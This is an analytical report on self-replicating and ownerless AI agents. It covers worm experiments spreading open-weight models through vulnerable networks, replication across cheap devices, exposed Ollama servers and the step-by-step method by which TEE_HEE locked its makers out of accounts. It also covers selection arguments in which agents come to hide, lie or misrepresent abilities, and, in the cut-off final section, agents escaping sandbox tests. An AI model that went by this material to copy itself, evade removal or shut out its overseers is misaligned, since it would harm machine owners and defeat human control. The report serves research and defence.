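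In the 81% of attempts that succeeded, Opus installed a Qwen model rather than a copy of itself, because it had no access to its own weights. Qwen had to do any further copying. Palisade Research found that a successful copy could repeat the process against a new target. If Opus attempts the first jump and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen attempts the next two, with one try at each, the chance that all three succeed is 0.81 × 0.33 × 0.33, or about 9%. More tries would raise that chance.

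The website Live in the Future lists other ways in which the test favoured the agents. The testers told them to replicate, and the scaffold approved every command without human review. The target machines had GPUs that could run the model and flaws that a competent administrator would have patched. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly similarly objects in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that the machines were soft targets. These are good reasons not to treat 81% as a success rate on the open internet, but a 27-billion-parameter model that anyone can download still completed the whole process in a third of its attempts.

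In June, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, described a worm that uses an open-weight model, run on captured machines, to direct its own copying. The model fits on a single GPU and doesn't depend on any company's service, so no provider can cut it off. When the worm captures a computer with a GPU, it starts another copy of the model there. On weaker machines it installs only the scaffold, which sends prompts to a captured machine that has a GPU. The researchers withheld many details of how the worm works and gave it no means of hiding.

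The worm ran 15 times, for a week each time, in a sealed virtual network of 33 machines with common security flaws. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The copies made further copies, for about five generations on average and seven at most. The worm also used published security notices to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, which an ordinary worm could not have done.

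In his newsletter, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37%. That is poor for any one attempt, but a worm can try again. If attempts were independent, three of them would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. (They aren't quite independent, because a machine that resists one attempt is more likely to resist the next.)

The worm reached half the network in about five days. If it started from one machine and grew steadily, it doubled about every 30 hours, with each copy making roughly 0.56 new copies per day. To reduce the number of copies at that growth rate, defenders would have to remove the average copy in less than two days. But nobody was removing copies in this experiment, and Guan and colleagues say they chose a worst case for the defence. Every machine could reach every other, whereas a careful company divides its network into parts.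 The worm used only known flaws, and it left traces that defenders could have detected.

Other evaluators had judged models of this size too weak for such work. Guan and colleagues suspect that the models reasoned well enough but knew too little, so they built a scaffold that supplied the missing facts when needed. If that explains the success, a test that gives a small model a plain scaffold will underestimate what somebody could get out of it with a better one, which also matters for the forecasts that came later.

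### Anthropic's experiments with small devices

All these agents needed decent computers. In their 12 October post, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether cheap household devices would be enough. They think small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. The copies might take days to double in number, but there would be no central point that anyone could switch off.

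The first of three main experiments tested whether a small model could get inference working on unfamiliar hardware, which matters because household devices vary so much. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of the 9 types of hardware. Small models also did better at the setup task when earlier copies left them notes. According to Nolan, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

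In the second experiment, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole model. Together the boxes ran it at 0.39 tokens a second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

A group of 15 boxes would write about 34,000 tokens a day. If an agent had to write 100,000 tokens to make one new copy, this would take about three days, which fits the researchers' guess about doubling times. Each new copy would also need 15 more boxes. Boxes go offline when people switch their televisions off. If the model has no spare boxes and each box has a 1% chance of going offline on a given day, all 15 stay online through the day 86% of the time. If the chance is 5%, they do so 46% of the time, and the average group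 would fail before writing 100,000 tokens.

The third experiment tested the whole cycle on a firewalled network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The researchers planted a worm on one machine, and it had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a working model running on each. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

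Two features made this test much easier than copying in the real world. The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on real-world success, The Dispute Index reports. The model that directed the copying also ran on a separate server, because the devices were too small to run it. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, also mentions that the tests left out some security steps.

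Zhou and Freeman extrapolated the "months away" estimate, which they call rough, from how fast small open-weight models had improved. If that pace continues, they expect one to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

### What survives the objections

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, replied on X that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. As Nolan reports, he pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were instructed to spread, and that the target machines had no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register made similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was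 more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

Kurtzer is right that Anthropic's third experiment involved no hacking, so it isn't enough evidence on its own. But Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm had already broken into machines with weak defences, and the worm used a model that fits on one GPU. His objection therefore doesn't show that a small model can't break into machines.

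The complaint about agency seems weaker to me as an objection to this post, because the post is about what models can do.

Anybody who downloads the model can write a one-line instruction telling it to spread. The complaint does apply to the claim that a small model would start spreading without such an instruction, since the experiments give no evidence for that.

The strongest objection is about self-replication. GLM-5.2 stayed on its server while smaller models went onto the devices, much as Opus stayed with Anthropic while Qwen went onto Palisade's machines. GLM-5.2 couldn't have copied itself onto the devices, because the compressed version would need more than 90 of the $55 boxes for memory alone, and it would run even more slowly than Gemma did on 15. If someone had shut down the one server, the copying would have stopped. According to the post, a real replicator wouldn't have this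 weakness. So the experiments tested the parts of a replicator separately, and no model both fitted on the devices and managed the whole cycle.

The remaining forecast is that a small model will soon be able to do both. It looks quite likely that small models will learn to string the steps together, since a 27-billion-parameter model had already done so in Palisade's test in May, with a different scaffold and better hardware. Whether they will soon do it on household devices is more doubtful. A more capable model won't finish the job faster on a TV box unless it is also smaller or needs fewer tokens. By early December 2026, nobody seemed to have published a test in which a small model completed the cycle while running on household devices. GPU machines with careless owners are the more immediate concern.

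### Machines that nobody is watching

Such machines exist, and a scan from November gives some idea of how their owners look after them. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the security firm Rapid7 searched for servers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own computer. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. It requires no login, so if the owner opens it to the internet, strangers can use its models and add new ones.

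Rapid7 found 7,675 open servers, and 4,209 (55%) showed signs that strangers had accessed them. On 1,817, somebody had loaded models from a bare network address. People with simple scripts could have done this without AI agents. But the scan is a partial answer to Kurtzer's objection about logins, and these servers would suit an agent better than a TV box because their owners set them up to run models.

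The scan also gives a hint about takedowns, which the replication tests hardly measured. Rapid7 found the strangers' traces still in place, so many owners either hadn't noticed them or hadn't cleaned up. A copy on a server like that might last much longer than the 12.5 days in the example. One scan can't show how much longer, because it misses every server whose owner had already removed the traces or closed the port.

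But an agent that relied on these servers would soon run out of room. A family that doubled every 35 days would grow from one copy to 7,675 in about 15 months, and one that doubled every 30 hours, like the undisturbed worm, would do so in about 16 days. Because Rapid7 could find the servers from outside, others can too, including people who want to warn the owners.

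## How an open-ended agent changes without supervision

An agent that runs for months on a server nobody checks has time to change as well as to copy itself. It can rewrite its own instructions, pick up habits from the people it deals with, and pass both on to its copies. How much it could change depends partly on whether it runs out of new things to try.

### Open-endedness

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing novelty and has no built-in stopping point. The term comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in software, robots and chemistry. The standard example is the evolution of life on Earth. In machine learning, people use the term for systems that keep generating new variants and save the interesting ones, instead of looking for a single best answer. The transcription agent would come closer to being open-ended if it moved from transcripts into subtitles,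 then dubbing, then services that nobody sells yet. It would not be open-ended if it only repaired its upload script whenever the freelance site changed.

Researchers first looked for open-ended evolution in closed simulations. The best known are Tierra and Avida, in which small programs copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for computing resources. Parasites evolved early on, followed by hyper-parasites that exploited them. But *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) recounts that both simulations eventually stopped producing novelty. The rules never changed and the surroundings were simple, so programs that had adapted to these conditions and to each other had little left to adapt to.

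Some researchers therefore think that open-ended evolution needs an open environment, and that the internet might be one. Hu and Rong compare it to the Earth, which stays full of life because energy keeps arriving from the sun. The comparison is loose, since the computers that ran Tierra had a steady supply of electricity. The programs lacked new problems, which people on the internet constantly supply by changing prices, redesigning websites and inventing new frauds. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Conversable Complexity* that agents can also create novelty by writing new tools and leaving them for other agents to find and build on, so the range of things an agent can do keeps growing. These are good reasons to expect novelty to last longer than it did in Tierra, but nobody has yet shown that it would continue indefinitely.

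### What can change in a running agent

The easiest thing for an agent to change is its memory. An OpenClaw agent, for example, can edit the text files that hold its notes and its description of itself. Najarro and colleagues describe a study called *Agents of Chaos*, in which researchers gave six OpenClaw agents email, chat and their own virtual machines. The agents adapted mainly through their memory files, and their weights did not change. They also passed unsafe instructions to each other.

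An agent's standing instructions are text, so it may be able to edit them. A transcription agent, for example, might add a line telling itself to ask customers how to spell names. It could also write a new tool, such as a script that removes background noise, or switch to a cheaper model. Changing its model's weights is much harder, because the agent would need an open-weight model, examples to train it on, and rented processors.

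An agent can deliberately improve itself by proposing a change, testing it, and keeping it if the test goes well. The philosopher Maarten Boudry describes one such research system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and runs that version on coding tests. Versions that do well are more likely to be picked for further changes. Boudry points out that people chose the tests and so still decide what counts as an improvement.

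An unsupervised agent has to choose its own test, and the obvious one is profit. Suppose the transcription agent, with the same costs and fees as before, sells half of its attempts and makes $75 a day. It then tries skipping its proofreading step, which cuts the cost of an attempt from $2 to $1 but lowers the share of accepted transcripts from 50% to 47%. Profit rises to $79, so the agent keeps the change. Skipping the step would raise profit as long as the share fell by less than five percentage points. The agent could make many such changes, each one profitable, and end up doing noticeably worse work.

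Leaving out proofreading changes how the agent pursues its goal. The goal itself would change if the agent replaced "transcribe these recordings" with "earn money" in its instructions, which could happen in one careless edit. Goals can also drift without an edit. The model reads its instructions together with whatever the scaffold retrieves from memory, so a year of notes about late payers may change how it interprets "satisfy the customer". A new model may interpret the same words differently. Such drift is hard to notice from outside, because an agent with a new goal may keep delivering transcripts until something else pays better.

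### Spore.fun

Spore.fun is probably the closest anyone has come to running Tierra on the open internet. Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network, which rents out trusted execution environments, launched it on 25 December 2024. Each agent combines a language model with a memory and a file of settings that serves as its genome.

A new agent issues its own memecoin, a joke cryptocurrency like GOAT, and promotes it on X. Money from the coin goes into the agent's treasury, which should cover the rent on its sealed computer. If the coin's total value reaches $500,000, the software creates a child with its own wallet and coin, and copies the parent's settings with random changes to things like how often to post. An agent whose coin doesn't reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, deletes itself. Hu and Rong write that the deleted agent's remaining money goes to a shared treasury. Chaffer,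 Cotlage and Goldston (2025) write in *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* that it goes to the parent, and that people who own the parent's coin vote on the children's traits.

Hu and Rong followed the project from January to April 2025. They read 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced payments on the blockchain, and interviewed the developers. The original agent had two direct descendants, Adam and Eve, followed by generations of six, four and one. By 18 May, all 13 descendants had stopped running, while the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet and a coin worth $1.1 million.

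Adam and Eve had identical code, but after about two weeks of talking to different people, they gave opposite answers to a developer's proposal to let the public contribute traits to their children. Adam posted that it wanted no "human-interaction features" in its descendants, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the agents' different memories and say that it doesn't show conscious intent. But language models also give different answers by chance, and with only two agents, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from memory.

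Memory also made the agents easy to manipulate. They stored every reply they received, and trolls found that an agent would start repeating an insult if they sent it often enough.

People shaped the results at nearly every stage. Traders poured money into Adam's and Eve's coins almost as soon as the coins existed, before either agent could have done much to earn it. Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution is less Darwinian the more an individual's success depends on accident instead of its own traits. Here, whether an agent reproduced or failed could depend on whether traders were in the middle of a craze, however good or bad its settings were.

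The developers intervened as well. "Snipers", traders and bots that watch for new coins, bought the children's coins as soon as they appeared and left little for ordinary buyers. The developers' first patch spread each launch over seven candidate coins and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Their later patch had the agent keep a coin's address secret until early buying looked normal. Programmers created these defences, although Hu and Rong describe the process as an evolutionary arms race. The developers also had a kill switch. Tong turned Adam's and Eve's remarks into separate breeding policies for their descendants.

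Hu and Rong accept that the five generations did not show open-ended evolution. Spore.fun did show that agents can issue coins, attract money and launch child agents under rules written by people. An older project by Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, reported in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024), produced more descendants with much simpler programs, which sold pictures and used the proceeds to copy themselves. There were 225 of them on a test network, and buyers' taste in pictures determined which ones multiplied.

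### The selection argument

Agents could also come to behave differently as a group even if no single agent changed its goal. The best-known version of this argument is by Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Applied to self-maintaining agents, it has four premises:

1. Copies of an agent vary.
2. New copies inherit some of their parents' variations.
3. Some variations help a copy to last longer or make more copies.
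4. Nobody corrects the result.

If all four hold, the population comes to consist of agents that do what keeps them running, whatever the first one's instructions were.

The first three are the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Anything that meets them is subject to selection, including software. Hendrycks wrote mainly about AI that companies build and sell. In one of his examples, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell them not to get caught. Agents with the looser rule have more options, so they tend to do better and companies copy them more. Hendrycks calls the likely result "selfish" behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. His argument depends on competition weakening companies' efforts to correct this, but ownerless agents may have no company to correct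 them.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested the argument on populations of 20 agents, which used the same Claude model and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents answered an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, there was no penalty for wrong answers, but each token of output cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers' program replaced it with a new agent, whose instructions were reworded from those of one of the five most profitable agents. In a third condition there was no money, and the program replaced two agents at random each round.

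| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The agents received no feedback and did not know about the payments or the bankruptcies, so they could not have been strategising. Where tokens cost money, instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" spread because they made agents cheaper to run. Accuracy collapsed as a side effect, since the model needs to write out its working to get these sums right. In eight of this market's ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

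Accuracy also rose under random replacement. That could be chance, or rewording may tend to produce more careful instructions even without selection. The collapse in the token market is clearer evidence of selection because it went against any such tendency. It does not show that the same would happen on the internet, because the researchers built the experiment to meet Lewontin's conditions and their program did all the copying.

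### Whether the premises hold

Computers can copy files exactly, and Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses multiply without mutating. If every new transcription agent started from the same master file, it wouldn't inherit its parent's habits, and the second premise would fail. But an agent that passes on its current memory and instructions also passes on whatever it has picked up. According to a statement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research on a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Whether the second premise holds therefore depends largely on how somebody writes the copying script.

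Agents might also guard their goals, for the same reason Omohundro gives for resisting shutdown: an agent whose goal changes will probably achieve less of what it wants now. Boudry and Friederich think that intelligent agents might plan their own evolution by explicit criteria. If every copy kept an identical goal and checked new copies against it, selection would have no differences in goals to act on, though it could still act on differences in method, such as whether to proofread. The copies would also have to check more than the goal's wording, because memory and a change of model can alter how an agent interprets it. If only some copies guard a goal of honest work, they may run out of money while less scrupulous copies keep running, so the population can become less honest without any honest agent changing its goal.

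Boudry's objection about time is more persuasive for complex new abilities than for behaviour a model can already produce. He thinks a drive for self-preservation would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve, unless somebody programmed it. In Pilgrim and colleagues' runs, accuracy collapsed after fewer than 50 replacements, but the model could already give short, careless answers, and selection only had to make them common. Language models can already write lies, flattery and excuses to avoid being shut down, so these could spread quickly too. A complex new ability might take far longer.

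Growth rates give a rough idea of how fast a variation spreads. The earlier family of transcription agents loses 8% of its copies a day to takedowns. Suppose one copy in a hundred has a variation that lowers this rate to 7%. The ratio of these copies to the others grows by about 1% a day, so they make up half the population after (ln 99) / 0.01, or about 460 days. If the variation lowers the rate to 4%, this takes about 115 days. A variation that starts in a single copy will often die out by chance before it can spread. With a 7% takedown rate, the probability of this is 70%.

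The objection with the most evidence is that markets reward useful conduct. Boudry and Friederich compare today's AI to domesticated animals such as dogs, many of which people have bred to be meek and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, even sycophantic, and gives it no desire to dominate. In Pilgrim and colleagues' first market, where wrong answers were expensive, selection did produce accurate agents.

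But customers can only reward what they notice. Someone who orders a transcript of a two-hour interview is unlikely to listen to the whole recording again, so an agent can invent fluent sentences without being caught. Pilgrim and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, warn that even deliberate breeding can go wrong, because breeders judge an AI by its behaviour and tests may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that animal breeders worked this way for millennia. That reply is fair for AI companies, which test their models extensively, but a customer buying one transcript checks much less. An agent that runs on stolen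 computing or is funded by a speculative coin doesn't need satisfied customers.

The fourth premise is rarely entirely true, because hosting firms and websites remove agents that cause trouble. But they can remove only the agents they notice, so the survivors tend to be harder to notice. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria behind unless they kill every bacterium. The comparison is a little too pessimistic, because an agent can also avoid removal by giving nobody a reason to complain. Selection would favour whichever takes less effort, hiding or behaving well, and people can make hiding harder by making misconduct easier to detect.

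So the argument works best for a population of agents that pass on their memories, earn money in ways that nobody checks, and have no owner. It is much weaker for a single agent, because a transcription agent whose habits drift, for example, may just as easily go bankrupt.

### The comparison with feral animals

Hu and Fangting call an agent "feral" once it has lost its owner, for example because the owner died. It keeps the abilities it had under human care, but nobody now watches for drift or corrects it. They take two ideas from biology. The first is that feral populations develop in new directions under new pressures rather than simply turning back into their wild ancestors. The second is that they do harm because they are good at surviving, not because they malfunction. Free-roaming cats in the United States, for example, are good hunters and kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds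 a year.

The comparison is a useful warning that an agent can do damage without breaking or turning malicious. For instance, an agent that is very good at finding customers could flood a freelance site with thousands of bids. The biology is also somewhat reassuring. *Getting Back to Nature*, the review of feral animals and plants that Hu and Fangting rely on, notes that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild. An agent that depends on a phone number or a company's model has a similar handicap.

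Hu and Fangting name two ways in which agents look worse than feral animals. A government can exterminate feral animals as a last resort, but it has no equivalent for agents on a blockchain. A feral population also usually starts when a few animals escape, whereas a single agent that nobody can shut down would be enough.

Other differences make the comparison less alarming. Boudry and Friederich count an animal as feral when it controls its own breeding. Losing an owner doesn't make an agent reproduce, so a lone transcription agent that outlives its programmer isn't feral by that standard. Cats descend from wild hunters and kept the instinct to hunt, whereas an AI model has no wild ancestor, only the text and training that people gave it. That training stays in the weights until someone or something changes them, so an ownerless agent on an unchanged model would keep much of its domestication,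 including any faults it started with.

Hu and Fangting go further and suggest that an agent left alone long enough will in effect develop purposes of its own, because only the habits that sustain it survive. They offer this as speculative design, and it is a claim about which agents would still be running. Someone who surveyed ownerless agents fifty years from now would find only those whose habits had covered their running costs. It does not follow that a particular agent left alone today will develop such habits.

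## Agents released or abandoned by their owners

An agent can end up running with nobody in control in three ways. In a release, the operator deliberately gives up control, for instance by locking the agent's passwords away where no person can read them. In an abandonment, control lapses because the operator dies, loses the keys or stops paying attention. In an escape, the agent gets beyond the computers or permissions its operator assigned it, against the operator's wishes. Publishing an open-weight model is none of these, because no agent runs until somebody builds one around the model.

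Escape, release and abandonment can call for different precautions. Containment can prevent an escape, since the operator wants it to work, but it can't prevent a release, because the operator is the one who lets the agent out. To prevent a release, somebody has to change the operator's mind, threaten a penalty, or persuade hosting firms to refuse the agent. Abandonment is probably the easiest to prevent, because most owners wouldn't object to a precaution. The transcription agent's programmer, for example, could add a timer in advance that shuts the agent down if she dies or loses interest and stops renewing it each month.

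### Ray's reserve for digital organisms

People were planning to release programs onto the internet long before language models existed. In March 1995, *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) asked the owners of thousands of computers to donate their spare processing time. Thomas Ray, the biologist who had created Tierra, wanted its self-copying programs to evolve across all these machines at once. He hoped for a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution that produced most of the main kinds of animal. Computers are most idle while their users sleep, so he imagined the programs migrating around the planet every day to stay on the dark side. People would domesticate any useful programs and remove their ability to reproduce before selling them.

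Ray argued that this plan was safe because Tierra is itself a containment facility. Its organisms use the instructions of a virtual computer that exists only as software. Outside that virtual computer, they are only data and cannot run. The Tierra software, which does not evolve, would carry them between machines and limit how much they could send. Ray compared this to email, where nobody controls the people who write messages, and they are sometimes malicious, but the mail program handles what they write as data. According to the *Network Tierra FAQ*, an organism that tried to move to an address outside the reserve would go to the closest matching address inside it. The owner of each machine had to choose to install Tierra and could turn it off at any time.

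So Ray meant to let the programs evolve freely but keep control over where they could run. Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project, and at a workshop on it nobody considered an escape realistic. The participants worried more that an outsider would plant a program in the reserve and use the volunteers' machines to crack codes. The programs evolved only modestly. Ray later reported in *Evolution of Complexity* that they had gone from two types of cell (parts that run different sections of the code) to three.

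The containment argument was a good one for Tierra, but it doesn't apply to AI agents, whose scaffolds run commands on real computers. The email comparison fails too, because an agent that reads its email may treat a message as an instruction. A person who releases an AI agent can also rent computers for it without asking for volunteers.

### How TEE_HEE locked its makers out

An owner who promises to leave an agent alone can't prove she is doing so while she still knows its passwords. In 2024, developers from Nous Research and the Teleport team at Flashbots, a blockchain research group, tried to solve this problem with TEE_HEE, an agent that had an X account and an Ethereum wallet. They put its scaffold, memory and secrets inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor.

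The wallet was the easy part, because whoever has the key has the money. The X account was harder, because X helps people who have lost their passwords to get back in. The handover went roughly like this:

1. The program inside the TEE generates the wallet's secret key and never sends it out. Only the program can spend the money.
2. The developers give the program the password to an email account. The program checks that the account has no recovery options, then changes the password to a new one that it has generated itself. The developers can no longer open the mailbox.
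3. The program logs in to X, changes that password as well, and links the account to the mailbox. It removes any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. If the developers now click "forgot password", the reset message goes to a mailbox they can't read.
4. The processor issues a signed certificate, called an attestation, which contains a fingerprint of the software in the TEE and the name of the X account. Anyone can compare this fingerprint with the published code and confirm that the program has taken over the account.

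After that, TEE_HEE posted every 30 minutes, and its makers could not edit its posts. They had already influenced it a great deal by writing the code and choosing the model. They could also still stop the agent because, as Nous Research points out, it ran on a single machine that they could shut down. They had also built in a timer that would make the program print the account passwords to a log seven days after launch, so that a person could take the account back. The release was therefore designed to be temporary, though other developers could leave the timer out.

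The host (whoever runs the machine) can switch off a sealed agent but can't read its secrets or change its behaviour. If the host is a stranger on a network of rented machines, the deployer may not even be able to switch the agent off.

Making the chip doesn't give the chip maker, Intel in this case, a way to switch the agent off. But the signature on the attestation depends on Intel's key, so anyone who controlled that key could vouch for a fake TEE. A flaw in the chip could also expose the secrets inside. The certificate shows whether the machine's firmware is a version known to be secure, but that only helps with flaws that are already known.

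TEE_HEE's model ran outside the TEE. The program sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, and Nous Research acknowledges that it trusted OpenRouter to handle them faithfully. OpenRouter could have cut the agent off, or steered it by altering the replies, without touching the TEE. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) notes that Nvidia's Blackwell processors can also run a model inside a TEE. An agent that ran an open-weight model this way would not need an outside provider.

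If the transcription agent's programmer sealed it up in this way, the hosting firm and the freelance site could still cut it off. She would have lost control of it, although she is the person most likely to notice if the transcripts got worse.

### Why people give up control

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience deploying agents like these, mostly developers and founders, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They emailed known developers, then asked for introductions to others. They also transcribed ten public talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit on AI agents and Ethereum, and sorted all the material by theme.

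The main motive Hu and colleagues found was distrust of other people. Someone who puts money into a fund managed by an agent may fear that the founder will sell everything and disappear. One interviewee said that "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped". Others distrusted companies that can alter or censor an agent. One said that AIs don't trick people the way humans do, which is doubtful, since Hu and colleagues themselves cite research on language models that deceive and make things up.

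Thirteen people who mostly know each other can't show how common any motive is, and people who build a technology have a reason to make their motives sound good. Still, this motive makes commercial sense, and it means that giving up control can be a selling point. It also complicates safeguards, because a kill switch that protects investors from a bad agent gives power back to the person they wanted to exclude. As a compromise, one developer suggests requiring approval from a group of keyholders, or a vote recorded on a blockchain, for changes to the agent.

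Profit is a weaker motive for release than it may seem, because an owner who wants to earn money from an agent has good reason to keep control of it. Hu and Fangting describe owners who deploy agents to earn money, keep the keys and collect the surplus. Release is more profitable only if it makes people hand over more money, as it might when buyers of an agent's coin fear that the founder will cash out. Hu and colleagues cite a total market value of $10 billion for such agents in December 2024, though much of that was surely speculation.

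Other people release agents as art or as an experiment. Truth Terminal began as performance art, and Spore.fun was an experiment in evolution. TEE_HEE was a bit of both. Its makers called it a social experiment, joked about setting a pet rock free, and said it had no connection with any coin. People with these motives don't need to release an agent permanently, since TEE_HEE's makers had made their point within a week.

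In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball reports meeting people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who told him that they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Some had performance art in mind, and others were fanatically committed to the idea that computation can never be unsafe because it is only mathematics. Ball doesn't name them or say how many there were, and they may never carry out their plans. I would still take the report seriously, because the plan needs no secret technology and one determined person with money could attempt it. An artist might agree to a time limit, but someone who thinks that no program can be dangerous has no reason to accept one, and warnings about harm won't persuade them. The remaining options are penalties and hosts that refuse to run the agents. Ball thinks that such releases may one day count as crimes.

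### OpenClaw and Moltbook

In early 2026, it briefly looked as if a mass release of agents had already happened. The agent framework OpenClaw had first appeared in November 2025, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research* (2026). *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that OpenClaw runs permanently in the background on the user's machine, where a scheduler called the heartbeat starts it every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist. The agent therefore keeps working while its user is asleep or has forgotten about it.

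On 28 January 2026, the developer Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit but only for agents. Users installed a file that added Moltbook to their agent's checklist. The agent then regularly downloaded instructions from Moltbook's server and followed them. Whoever ran that server could therefore change what every visiting agent did, so the agents were far from ownerless.

Within days of Moltbook's launch, agents had founded a religion about crustaceans and posted manifestos against humanity, and the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* showed that this number meant little. The security firm found the site's database open to anyone and counted about 17,000 human owners in it, or one for every 88 agents. Moltbook didn't limit registrations and had no way to check whether a post came from an AI or from a person with a script. *From Agent-Only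 Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) adds that one researcher showed a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

The best estimate of how many agents were acting on their own comes from *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), which covers Moltbook's first fourteen days. Li reasoned that an agent on a heartbeat posts at regular intervals, while an agent prompted by a person posts at irregular ones. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average but scores about 1.3.

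| Li's classification | Score | Share of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Below 0.5 | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 0.5 to 1.0 | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | Above 1.0 | 54.8% |

About 1,500 accounts were therefore autonomous by this measure. Li also traced six of the phenomena that made Moltbook famous, such as the religion, and none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

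Li was able to check the method after a security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours and every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, far more than in the data as a whole. This suggests that irregular accounts had more attentive owners, but it doesn't show that a person was behind each irregular post. An agent on a laptop also posts irregularly if its owner keeps closing the lid, while a simple script with no AI would look autonomous. I would treat 15% as a rough figure that could be too high or too low.

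"Autonomous" here means only that nobody seems to have prompted the individual posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people wrote the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and compares the result to a programmable persona. An OpenClaw agent normally ran on its user's own computer, and joining Moltbook required a person to vouch for it by email and with a post on X. None of these studies identifies a Moltbook agent that paid its own running costs or had no owner.

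The breach also provided weak evidence of abandonment. Three quarters of the agents that Li first classed as autonomous never reappeared in the later data. Some of their owners had probably not noticed that they needed to log in again. The agents may well have kept running, but they lost access to the site because nobody was looking after them.

### When the owner dies

A self-maintaining agent could last much longer without its owner. Hu and Fangting list three ways an agent on a blockchain can lose its owner: the owner dies, the owner loses the key, or the members of an online collective that owns it drift away and stop voting. In one of their invented scenes, a bereaved child has the death certificate, the will and a court order, but "no address to serve them to".

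When an agent's owner dies, the heir may legally own the agent without being able to control it. A court can decide that the transcription agent's wallet belongs to the programmer's sister, but she can't move the money without the key. If she finds the key and the server password, she can take over the agent and its money. If she finds neither but works out which firm hosts the agent, she can ask the firm to shut it down, though she still can't move the money. If the agent is in a TEE with no timer, even a complete list of the programmer's passwords won't let her change its instructions, because the programmer couldn't have changed them either. The family may also not know that the agent exists, in which case none of them will ask for it to be shut down.

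The programmer's death would also improve the agent's finances. With half of its attempts accepted, it makes $75 a day after costs. The programmer used to collect this money every Friday, but now it stays in the wallet. After a year the agent has about $27,000, enough to work for three more years without any sales, or to pay its fixed costs for 15 years if it stops taking jobs. It is more likely to fail because the freelance site emails the programmer to confirm her identity and she can't reply than because it runs out of money.

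## Agents that escaped from tests

Companies that develop new AI models can't find out what a model will do without running it, so they first run it in a sandbox, a set of computers with no open route to anything the model could harm. During 2026, agents from at least four developers reached real organisations' systems from sandbox tests.

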